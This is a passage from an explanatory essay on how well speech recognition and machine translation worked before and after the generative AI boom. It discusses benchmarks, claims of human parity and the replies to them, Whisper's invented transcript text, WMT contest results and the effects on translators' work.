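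The record is more useful for deciding what to examine. The 1954 demonstration is a reason to ask who chose the examples and how the system does on material its makers have not seen. ALPAC's arithmetic is a reason to count the hours people spend reading and correcting the output, and DEC's 59 maintenance staff are a reason to ask what the system will cost in its fifth year. Generative AI could do well or badly on any of these points, and only evidence about generative AI can show how it does.

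Past failures also can't show which methods will keep failing. In her 1983 textbook, one of the two leading introductions to AI, Elaine Rich took two sentences to dismiss learning programs that start from a random network, saying that none had had any success. Today's large language models also start training as networks of random numbers.

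## How good were speech recognition and translation before the generative boom?

One objection to the excitement about generative AI is that two of its most useful functions, speech recognition and translation, are old. People were dictating messages to their phones and reading foreign news through Google Translate years before ChatGPT appeared. If these tools already worked well, the boom deserves less credit for them. How well they worked depended on the speaker, the text and how much a mistake mattered, and researchers had tested much of this by 2022.

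### A five-year forecast that came true

In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, proposed a five-year programme of speech research, which DARPA funded. The group set its targets in advance. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers. With a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted task, it should get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time.

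Harpy, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University, met the targets in September 1976. It took spoken requests for documents, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. According to *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* by Raj Reddy, who led the research, Harpy got 3% of the words and 5% of the meanings wrong, and needed about a tenth of the computing the group had allowed for. Reddy called this one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget.

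However, much of this accuracy came from the restrictions. Harpy used a network of every sentence that the task's grammar allowed, so it only had to find the one that best fitted the sound. It also relied on sound patterns from the individual speaker. On strings of digits it got 2% of words wrong, but this rose to 7% with one set of patterns for 20 speakers and 11% over the telephone. Neither Harpy nor its sister system, Hearsay-II, could have been used to dictate a letter. Hearsay-II got 16% of sentences wrong with a simple grammar and 42% with a more complex one.

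### How a computer matched sound to words

The method that made dictation possible came from a third Carnegie Mellon system, Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974. Baker treated recognition as a problem of probability, and most later systems followed him. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, describe the parts, which work together roughly as follows:

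1. The software cuts the recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. It measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies, so a second of speech becomes about 100 lists of numbers.
2. An acoustic model estimates how likely each speech sound, such as the "s" or the "ee" in "speech", is to produce those numbers. Engineers train it on recordings with transcripts.
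3. A pronouncing dictionary gives the sounds in each word, and a hidden Markov model represents them as a chain of states. With every new slice, the chain either stays in the same state or moves on, so a drawled "speech" and a clipped one can match the same chain. The states are "hidden" because the software has only the sound to go on.
4. A language model estimates how likely the words are to occur in that order. The usual kind, an N-gram model, counts how often each word follows the previous one or two in a large collection of text.
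5. A search program combines these estimates and looks for the most probable sentence, dropping weak candidates as it goes. Without this pruning it would run into the combinatorial explosion.

If X is the sound and W is a possible sequence of words, the software looks for the W that maximises

P(X | W) · P(W).

The acoustic model and the dictionary supply P(X | W), the probability of the sound given the words, and the language model supplies P(W), the probability of the words without reference to the sound.

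*Rest in Peas* (2010), an essay on the failures of speech recognition, notes that "serve as the inspiration" is ten times as likely in English as the similar-sounding "serve as the installation". If a recording fits "installation" twice as well, a system that weighs both factors will still favor "inspiration" by five to one. That choice is usually right, but it is wrong if the speaker was describing an art gallery. Huang and colleagues still listed this as an unsolved problem in 2014. Systems confidently replaced names and other rare words, which often carry the most information, with common words that sounded similar.

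### Counting the mistakes

Researchers score a transcript by comparing it with one that a careful person has made. The word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words actually spoken.

Suppose a nurse says "do not give her the blue tablets before noon", and the software transcribes it as "do give her the new tablets before the noon". It dropped "not", replaced "blue" with "new" and added a "the". That is three errors in nine spoken words, so the word error rate is 3/9, or 33%. This measure gives the harmless extra "the" the same weight as the missing "not", which could harm the patient.

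Even a low word error rate can also leave mistakes in many sentences. If mistakes fell at random, a system with a 5% error rate would get all of a 20-word sentence right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At a 20% error rate, about one such sentence in 90 would be free of mistakes. Real mistakes cluster in difficult passages, so the actual share of correct sentences is higher, but someone still has to find the incorrect ones.

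### Dictation and Bill Gates's forecasts

The first dictation products of the 1980s made users pause after every word. In 1997 Baker's company, Dragon Systems, released NaturallySpeaking, which accepted continuous speech on a desktop computer. Huang and colleagues write that it took 15 years to develop and succeeded because of simplified algorithms that gave good results for the computing power they used, not because of radically new ones. Dictation programs of the late 1990s also learned new words, especially the names of people and places that a user mentioned often.

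That October Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, predicted that within ten years speech would be good enough to become "a standard part of the interface", alongside the keyboard and mouse. Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) quotes the forecast as the first of many. In 2005 the writer Matthew Paul Thomas combined Gates's forecasts into a single mock prediction with 18 target dates between 2001 and 2015, including the release of Windows XP. Tilkov's *See BillG follow the DRY Principle* (2005) reproduces it.

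Gates kept predicting wide use of speech recognition. In an interview quoted in Microsoft's *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition*, he conceded that speech was not yet better than the keyboard but expected it to go mainstream "somewhere over the next decade". In 2008 he predicted that within five years people would do more web searches by speech than by keyboard. TMCnet, a site covering the communications industry, reported this prediction with some disbelief.

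In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that many speech researchers in the 1990s also thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and kept saying so every year for decades. He calls Gates perhaps the most persistent voice and admits, with some embarrassment, that he made such promises himself. In his judgment, meeting those expectations took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

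Techdirt explained the delay by saying that better software would not have been enough, because an office where everyone talks to a computer is noisy and typing keeps a message private. The forecasts therefore combined a claim about accuracy with a claim about what people would prefer, and the second could be wrong even if the first was right. Techdirt also slightly overstated the 1997 forecast, since Gates had predicted that people would use speech alongside the keyboard, not instead of it.

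### The plateau and what ended it

By 2010, speech recognition seemed to have stopped improving. According to the essay *Rest in Peas*, accuracy on conversation had levelled off at about 80% in 2001, while people could reach 98%. More data and faster computers no longer helped. DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, and the American standards institute NIST had stopped testing systems on conversation. *Rest in Peas* concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had hit a dead end and that computers would have to understand language before they could transcribe it.

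*Rest in Peas* appeared just as neural networks began to improve speech recognition. Engineers first used them to replace the part of the acoustic model that scored how well a slice of sound fitted each state, and kept the rest of the system. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) recounts how error rates on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, fell from 14% to 8.0%, then 6.6%, 5.8% and, in early 2017, 5.5%. *Rest in Peas* was right that the older acoustic models could not get much better, but it mistook the limit of one method for the limit of the task, much as the 1983 textbook had dismissed networks that start from random numbers.

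Most people first used speech recognition on their phones. Apple built the assistant Siri into the iPhone in 2011, and Google and Microsoft offered web search by voice. The phone sent the sound to a remote server and received the text within a few hundred milliseconds. The companies could also use the recordings to improve their models. In 1976 Reddy had forecast a connected-speech system for $20,000 within ten years. It took longer, but in 2014 Huang and colleagues pointed out that phones offered a much better system for free.

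They also wrote that systems still failed "catastrophically" in conditions that would hardly trouble a human listener, such as background noise or an echoing room. Companies that tried to use a British English system in Scotland had run into difficulties. In Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, the writer describes giving up on Siri and says that having to change how one speaks is familiar to people whose first language is not English or whose names do not sound American.

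### Translation from examples

Translation also moved from rules to statistics and then to neural networks. Google launched its own statistical translation service in 2006. Such a system learns from millions of sentences that people have translated. It splits a new sentence into short phrases, looks up how translators have translated each one, and searches for the combination and order that seem most probable, using a language model to favour natural wording. Google said in April 2016 that more than 500 million people used the service.

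Later that year Google introduced a neural system. One network turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a second generates the translation one piece of a word at a time. An "attention" mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the source that matter most for each piece. The second network works on the same principle as a large language model, except that its predictions also depend on the source sentence. Because this kind of translation generates text with a neural network, it was generative AI by the usual definition, even though it came before the boom.

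To measure the gain, Google's engineers took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each of six language directions. People fluent in both languages rated the old system's translation, the new system's and a person's on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports these averages:

| Direction | Old system | Neural system | Human translator | Share of gap closed |
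|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Google's figure of roughly 60% fewer translation errors is the share of the score gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. Nobody had counted errors. For Chinese to English, the share is (4.263 − 3.694) / (4.636 − 3.694), or 60%. Measured against a perfect score of 6, the shortfall fell from 2.31 to 1.74, a drop of only 25%.

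The improvement was still large. On this scale, a 4 means that a translation keeps most of the meaning but may have grammatical mistakes. The neural system averaged above 4 in all six translation directions, and the old system had done so in five, so Google Translate was already useful for getting the gist of a simple sentence before 2016. The engineers warned that the test sentences were fairly simple and isolated, and that raters did not always fully understand the sentences. They left longer and harder texts for later.

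### Microsoft's claim about telephone calls

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recognition had reached human parity, meaning that it made no more mistakes than people. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, tested it on telephone calls that NIST had used in 2000. The calls came from two collections, Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

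Researchers had long quoted 4% as the human error rate on such calls, but Xiong and colleagues traced the figure to a "personal communication" with no supporting data. They measured the rate themselves by adding the recordings to Microsoft's weekly batch of work for a transcription company, without telling the transcribers. One person typed each transcript and a second corrected it. The transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, while Microsoft's system got 5.8% and 11.0% wrong. The Switchboard part has about 21,400 words, so the system made about 21 fewer errors there.

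IBM doubted the human figures and commissioned its own. Saon and colleagues had three transcribers, chosen for their good work on earlier projects, listen to each recording three or four times, and had a fourth person check the results. The best of the three got 5.1% wrong on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system, slightly better than Microsoft's, got 5.5% and 10.3% wrong. By this measure, it was close to people on calls between strangers but well behind on calls between friends.

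Both human figures are sound, but they measure different things. Microsoft's is the accuracy a customer would normally get from a transcription service. IBM's is the accuracy good transcribers achieve when they spend 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech, plus time for checking. A firm deciding whether to replace its usual transcription service would want Microsoft's comparison, while a court that needs an exact record would want IBM's.

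A bigger problem with the test was that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers also appeared in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. IBM's researchers wrote that their models were very good at memorising speech patterns from training. One of their models got 7.2% of words wrong on Switchboard but between 9.6% and 12.7% on five other sets of calls. Some of those calls may have been harder, but a new customer's voice would also be missing from the training data.

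Systems kept improving after 2017. In *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, an essay from 2021, the researcher Awni Hannun wrote that error rates on two of the most studied benchmarks had fallen below those of professional transcribers. Claims of parity on these tests were therefore at worst a few years early, but two benchmarks could not establish the much larger claim of parity on speech in general.

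### Microsoft's claim about Chinese news

Microsoft claimed parity again in March 2018, this time for translating news from Chinese into English. The claim attracted a lot of attention because ALPAC had seen no prospect of useful machine translation in 1966. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as having no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of the machine's translations and of human ones, meaning that any difference was small enough to be plausibly due to chance.

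They hired bilingual people through a crowdsourcing service to rate sentences from a standard set of news stories. A rater saw a Chinese sentence and one English translation, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately it conveyed the meaning. The sentences came singly and in random order. Each system received at least 1,827 ratings in the main test:

| Translation | Average rating |
|---|---|
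| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| New human translation, from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Older human translation supplied with the test | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service | 56.0 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The research system combined several models built on the transformer, then a new kind of neural network. It tied with one human translation and beat another, so the result depended on which translators it was compared with. Hassan and colleagues also found that some supposedly human translations were remarkably poor, partly because crowd workers often used online translation. The systems that Microsoft and Google offered the public online ranked near the bottom of the table.

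Failing to find a difference between two things is weaker evidence than showing that they are equal, because a small or insensitive test can miss a real gap. On three further samples of sentences, the new human translation scored higher than every version of the research system, though never by a significant margin. Hassan and colleagues did not claim that the system was free of errors or that the result would hold for other languages or subjects. They released their data, and within months two groups had used it to retest the claim.

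Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, changed the raters and the unit of text. They showed professional translators with at least three years' experience the human and machine versions side by side, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles. Four translators judged which version conveyed the Chinese original more accurately, and four others judged only which was better English.

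On single sentences, the translators judging accuracy chose the human version 86 times and the machine's 103 times, a difference that could easily be chance. On whole articles, they chose the human version 104 times and the machine's 74 times, a statistically significant difference. The translators judging the English preferred the human version in both cases, and more strongly for whole articles. One article, about an app for getting parked cars moved, shows why. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine, which translated each sentence separately, gave it three different names. Each name might pass in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article would think there were three apps.

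Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that half of the Chinese test sentences were another flaw in the test, because the organisers had translated them from English and Microsoft's system only had to translate them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and the sentences originally written in Chinese had a more varied vocabulary than the translated sentences.

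Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual language researchers rank the translations while seeing the neighbouring source sentences. The human translation ranked clearly higher on text originally written in Chinese, while the machine ranked slightly but not significantly higher on text originally written in English. The professionals saw a wider gap between human and machine than the researchers did, and agreed with one another more often. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings, which came from crowd workers judging isolated sentences, and found that the human translation was significantly better there too when they kept only the text originally written in Chinese.

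The last result is the most damaging to the claim because it needed no new raters or methods. The two replies partly conflict, since Läubli and colleagues had also used only original Chinese and still found no difference in accuracy on single sentences. Their test was small, with fewer than 200 such judgments. But both groups found human translators ahead once raters had some context, as people normally do when they read the news.

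Microsoft's system was excellent at translating news sentences, and professional translators comparing whole articles for accuracy still preferred the machine's version 37% of the time. But Microsoft overclaimed when it described the system as the equal of professionals.

### Whose speech the systems recognised

Benchmark results are also a poor guide to how well a product works for a particular person. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, 2020) tested commercial speech services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used almost 20 hours of audio, with 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by clip length and the speaker's age and gender.

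The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service did best, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's worst, at 45% and 23%, possibly because it transcribed speech as it arrived rather than waiting for the whole clip. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the transcripts of Black speakers' clips, against 1.6% for white speakers. Black men had the highest error rate, 41%.

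The evidence suggested that the gap came from the services' acoustic models, which had probably been trained on too few recordings of African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many of the Black speakers used to varying degrees. The gap was equally large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Vocabulary did not explain it, since the services could recognise 98% to 99% of the words that each group used. Grammar did not seem to explain it either, since the Black speakers' word sequences were, on average, slightly easier for three public language models to predict.

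The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in North Carolina, Washington and Rochester, New York, so region may explain part of the difference. In Rochester, where speakers used the fewest features of the dialect, the median error rate was 20%, close to the white speakers' rate. This pattern is consistent with dialect explaining the difference, but the study had too few speakers in each place to confirm it.

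More than three years after Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.8% on telephone calls, the best commercial service still got 15% of words wrong in ordinary interviews, even when the speakers were white. The problem continued after 2022. *Decoding disparities*, a 2024 study of patients talking with nurses at home, found that Amazon's general service had an average word error rate of 59%, and that error rates were again lower for white patients.

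### What people could rely on by 2022

Speech recognition was most dependable when there were few choices or the speaker could see the result. As early as 2010, saying "one" to an automated telephone line worked about as well as pressing the button. Voice search and simple commands were also reliable enough for many people, because a failed request wasted only a few seconds. Dictation could save time even with an error in every other sentence, since the person dictating knew what the text should say and could correct it.

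Transcripts that nobody checked were less reliable, especially those of conversations, noisy recordings or speakers whose accents were rare in the training data. Some of the worst errors were in medicine. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review of research on clinical records, cites an evaluation in which Google's and Amazon's systems got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time. A patient may use those sounds to answer yes or no. Systems almost never correctly transcribed the name of the heart drug metoprolol succinate, and in radiology they confused left with right.

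By 2022, machine translation was good enough for reading a foreign website or following a simple message in a widely spoken language. It also gave translators a useful first draft. In Microsoft's 2018 test, when people corrected Google Translate's output, its rating rose from 54.1 to 67.3, almost level with a translation from scratch. In the 1960s, editing machine output took longer than translating. Quality was lower for languages with little translated text to learn from.

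Contracts, medical instructions and anything for publication still needed a human translator or a careful editor. Users could spot mistakes in dictation more easily than in translation, because someone who needs a translation usually cannot read the original. Neural systems made translation mistakes even harder to notice because they wrote more fluently than older systems. Hassan and colleagues found words missing in about one in eighteen of the 500 sentences they checked from their best system.

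## What did generative models add to speech recognition and translation?

Useful speech recognition and translation existed before the generative boom, and critics of the boom draw three different conclusions from this. Some say generative AI gets credit for older work. Others say earlier waves of AI produced useful tools even though investors lost money, so a good translation app doesn't show that today's spending will pay off. The most dismissive say the new systems add little to what people already had.

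### Older work and disappointed investors

History supports the complaint about credit. According to an essay from the University of Edinburgh, Claude Shannon formalised probabilistic language models in 1948, and their use in speech recognition and translation spread in the 1970s and 1980s. The first language model on today's scale appeared in 2007 as a component of Google Translate. People who used Google Translate in 2010 were already relying on a very large language model, although it could not hold a conversation.

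The point about investors also holds up, at least for voice assistants. Thomas Haigh recalls in Communications of the ACM that these assistants were supposed to make fortunes for their makers. Amazon instead lost tens of billions of dollars on its Alexa devices, fired thousands of workers and cut the devices back to basic functions. Alexa could recognise a request for a timer or a song well enough, but such requests earned Amazon very little, so the losses are evidence about its business plan and almost none about speech recognition.

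Whether the new systems add little is a question about what they can do, and tests can answer it.

### What the transformer changed

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, came out of translation research. Researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French.

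Google's 2016 translation system already used attention, but its networks still processed a sentence in order, and each step had to wait for the one before. The transformer dropped this chain. It represents every word as a list of numbers and updates all the lists at once, using attention to mix in information from other words. For each word, the network computes a "query" q, a "key" k and a "value" v, which are themselves lists of numbers. The weight that word i gives to word j is

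a(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i) · k(m) / √d),

where d is the length of the query and the sum runs over every word m. The new list for word i is the average of all the values, weighted by a(i, j).

Translating "The driver parked the crane by the lake" into German requires choosing between Kran, the machine, and Kranich, the bird. Suppose that, for "crane", the scaled scores of "driver", "parked" and "lake" are 2, 1 and 0. Ignoring the other words, the formula gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new list for "crane" draws mostly on "driver", which suggests the machine. Training sets the numbers that produce these scores. A real transformer repeats the step in many layers, with several sets of weights in each.

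During training, the model can process all the words in a text at the same time, so engineers can spread the work over many processors. The best model in the 2017 paper trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips and beat all earlier systems on a standard English-German translation test. But the model compares every word with every other, so a text 100 times as long needs 10,000 times as many comparisons.

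ChatGPT is built on the transformer, the T in GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer"). The transformer was improving translation years before the boom, and in 2018 Microsoft claimed human parity for a translation system that used it. Critics are right that ChatGPT did not start this progress, but because chatbots and translation systems share this design, it is hard to treat translation as the real technology and chatbots as the hype.

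### Whisper and unfamiliar voices

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that anyone can download, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of recordings that already had transcripts on the internet, more than a third of them in languages other than English. The researchers tried to remove transcripts that other speech recognisers had written, so that Whisper would not learn those programs' mistakes.

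Whisper is a transformer. One half processes 30 seconds of sound at a time, and the other half writes the transcript token by token, much as a language model writes a reply. This one network replaces the several models that older recognisers used, and can also identify the language and translate speech into English.

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a recogniser trained on audiobooks. On a standard audiobook test, both got 2.7% of words wrong. On 13 other collections, the audiobook system's error rate averaged 29.3% and Whisper's averaged 12.8%, although Whisper had not trained on those collections. One of the 13 was the archive that supplied the recordings of Black speakers for the 2020 study of racial disparities. The audiobook system got 35.6% of words wrong on that archive, and Whisper got 16.2% wrong.

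Whisper's error rate was 13.8% on Switchboard, the set of telephone calls on which IBM's system had reached 5.5% in 2017. The two teams' scoring rules differed somewhat, and IBM, unlike Whisper's makers, had trained its system on calls of the same kind. Whisper's main advance was that one system transcribed unfamiliar voices and recordings fairly well, which matters more to most users than a record on one benchmark. The audiobook system was also a weak baseline. Radford and colleagues found Whisper competitive with the best commercial services on long recordings, so its gain over products people could already buy was smaller.

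### Words that nobody spoke

Whisper also sometimes invents sentences, which older recognisers rarely did. When the sound is faint or the speaker pauses, the part of the model that generates text may continue with words that are likely to come next but weren't spoken. Older systems usually replaced a word with one that sounded similar, and a reader could often guess the original. An invented sentence can be fluent and fit the subject, so a reader without the recording has no reason to doubt it.

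Allison Koenecke, who led the study of racial disparities, and other researchers measured this fault in *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). They ran about 13,000 short clips through Whisper in 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. In roughly 1% of the clips, Whisper added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these additions harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about someone. The additions were more common in clips with more silence.

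The 1% rate applies to each clip, so if inventions occurred at random, a recording made up of 100 such clips would have a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Inventions also barely raise the word error rate, since ten invented words in a 1,000-word transcript add only one percentage point.

The problem persisted in later versions of Whisper. Researchers preparing a translation contest in 2025 transcribed videos with the third version of Whisper's largest model, but had to return to the second version where the third invented text or left out punctuation. They did not report how often this happened. The 1% figure comes from an unusual group of speakers and a 2023 version of Whisper, so it is a reason to check transcripts against the audio, but it can't be applied to every recogniser in use today.

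### Language models enter the translation contest

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a contest that tests systems on texts that are new that year. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) wrote in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the era of large language models had arrived but machine translation was "Not Solved Yet". A year later, all but one of the 36 competing teams used generative language models, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The organisers added 24 more systems, including general-purpose models and popular online translation services.

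The 2025 contest avoided the main flaws of Microsoft's 2018 test. Every text was originally written or spoken in the source language, and raters saw whole passages in context. The organisers also picked news, social media posts and video clips that a program predicted would be hard to translate. The raters, many of them professional translators, marked each error and scored each passage from 0 to 100.

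Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, finished in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. In ten of those, it equalled or beat the human translation. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that had them. For English into Chinese, the human translation scored 82.1, behind ten machine systems. The best system, a fairly small language model called Algharb that was trained further for translation, scored 88.4.

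Raters judged one of the online services, which the organisers anonymised as "B", in six pairs:

| From English into | Human translation | Best general-purpose model | Online service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 51.8 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 60.2 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 78.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 67.2 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 90.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1.7 |

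For Serbian, the general-purpose model was only slightly better than the online service, but the gap was about 26 points for Icelandic and 28 for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. Those two gaps are far too large to call the newer systems a minor improvement. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for Egyptian Arabic. If the service did the same, an Egyptian reader might still have understood its translation despite the score of 1.7.

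The results don't show that machines translate better than the best translators. Kocmi and colleagues note that the agencies' translations had not gone through the editing that a published book or sworn document gets. Counting errors may also favour safe, literal translations. In a closer study of 40 Serbian documents, one researcher also marked passages that departed from the English wording but sounded completely natural. These made up about 4% of the human translation and 3.5% of Gemini's, but roughly 1% or less of online service B's. Gemini still made fewer errors than the human translator.

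Translation into Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, failed. Systems often wrote Swahili instead, and the best scored 9.8. The human translation scored only 9.6, so that translation or the ratings were probably flawed too, but the organisers judged the systems' output largely unusable.

### Harder texts in 2026

Several teams have published results on the texts of the 2026 contest, though most used language models as judges. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, compared a new translation model from the company Cohere with established services. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and each row uses its own measure, so only the figures within a row are comparable:

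| Test | Google Translate | DeepL | Cohere's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, easier texts (WMT24++) | 80.8 | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| 2026 contest texts | 68.2 | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| Following a customer's glossary | 38.1 | 47.8 | 89.7 |
| Keeping web and data formats intact | 48.8 | 64.5 | 93.7 |
| Long texts | 21.3 | 56.5 | 48.9 |

Cohere sells the winning model, and its lead researcher also helps organise the contest, as the paper discloses. The first two rows suggest why people disagree about how much has changed. The three systems did equally well on easier texts, so someone who translates simple messages between major languages may notice little difference. Even an early version of Cohere's model translated more than 90% of its training documents without a major error. Cohere's model did better than Google Translate on difficult texts and special instructions.

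The tie on easier texts may come partly from the measure. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) checked three automatic measures against human ratings and found that two of them, including the one Cohere used for the easier texts, could barely rank good translations. It also used automatic measures to choose the best of up to 26 translations for each of 3,277 documents, and about 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. For Kazakh, 54 of 198 were in another language, nearly always Russian. The measures had given high scores to fluent text that many Kazakh readers could understand but that was not in the language requested.

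*Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, reports a wider gap on the 2026 texts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 89.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 89.2, against 66.5 for Microsoft Translator and 60.3 for the Chinese service iFlytek. These averages leave out the three smallest languages. On another test, which paired 64 less common languages with English, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.8 and Microsoft's service scored 79.4.

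Automatic scores are unreliable for the smallest languages. On translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1 with one automatic judge and 71.8 with another. Both judges put it well ahead of Microsoft's service, so the ranking is more believable than the scores themselves. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere had a related problem when they trained their system using a language model's judgments. The system got worse in a few less common languages because the judge was weak in them.

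Human ratings from 2026 are consistent with the automatic scores. Kanojia and colleagues entered their selected translations in the contest. Raters placed them level with the strongest systems when the selection had kept a leading commercial model's output, and as much as 17 points behind when it had not.

Translation models still make many mistakes in ordinary use. In 5,000 real samples, 56% of the translations by Tencent's previous model had at least one accuracy problem, and 21% left something out or added something. The new model cut the rate of omissions and additions by 74%, to about 5.5% of translations.

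### Translation in the ear

Consumer devices now combine speech recognition and translation. Apple brought live translation to its AirPods earphones in September 2025, starting with five languages. A year later, Meta launched a live transcription model, trained on more than 70 languages, for captions, voice assistants and recordings with several speakers (Stasimioti, 2026, *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription*).

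A launch shows that a company thinks a product is ready to sell, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The 2025 WMT results are better evidence, although they didn't test live translation. Speech was the hardest kind of text overall, probably because the translations repeated errors in the automatic transcripts. For English into Estonian, the best system scored 71.0 on speech, 83.0 on news and 96.8 on fiction. For Icelandic, speech scored only about a point below news. The organisers chose difficult clips of 30 to 50 seconds, so systems should do better on a request for directions.

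Live translation is harder still because the software can't wait for the whole speech. A German sentence may put its main verb at the end, so a translation earphone has to either delay the translation until then or predict the verb.

### What happened to translators

Machine translation was already reducing demand for translators before ChatGPT. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Most of those years came before the generative boom, so this is good evidence for the critics' point about credit. It also shows that a tool can change a profession while still making many mistakes.

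Generative models make different translation mistakes from older systems. The blog post *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes Victoria Livingstone, who used to proofread translations. Google Translate once turned "HIP's asthma program", where HIP was a health insurance plan, into Spanish for asthma of the hip. ChatGPT now translates the phrase correctly, even without the rest of the brochure for context. But it literally translated a public notice that compared water pollution to rubber duckies. Livingstone's Mexican colleague had found that image bizarre, so the two had settled on "toys".

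Livingstone also mentions a British company that offers to translate a novel with AI for $100. No human translator could work for that, so publishers who accept the quality will stop hiring translators for some books. For other texts, translators' work is moving towards correcting machine drafts. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank the 2026 entries. Machine drafts corrected by people came first, and human translations from scratch came in the middle. This may only reflect a bias in the model towards wording that stays close to the original. If the ranking is right, a translator who edits can still improve on the best machine translations, but the client is buying fewer hours of skilled work.

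### One model for many jobs

Most of the models that did best at WMT were not built for translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 also write programs and answer questions, and the organisers asked them to translate without giving them any examples. Before the boom, a company that wanted to transcribe a meeting, translate the transcript, shorten it and draft a reply needed a separate system for each job, and no dependable system existed for some of them. Now one general-purpose model can do most of this, and a user can add conditions in plain language, such as "use the polite form and leave product names in English". The glossary scores above show how poorly an established service handles such conditions.

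A specialised model can translate nearly as well as a general one with less computation. Tencent's averaged 88.5 across four groups of translation tests, compared with 92.1 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and it uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. But Tencent's and Cohere's translation models are language models with extra training, so they also depend on the technology behind the generative AI boom.

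Generative models brought large gains on difficult texts and less common languages, and they do jobs that no earlier translation program could. For simple tasks such as reading a French menu, most of the benefit was already available by 2016. The argument from older tools is right about where the technology came from and about the risk to investors, but wrong if it is taken to mean that generative models added little.

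## How far does the comparison with crypto hold?

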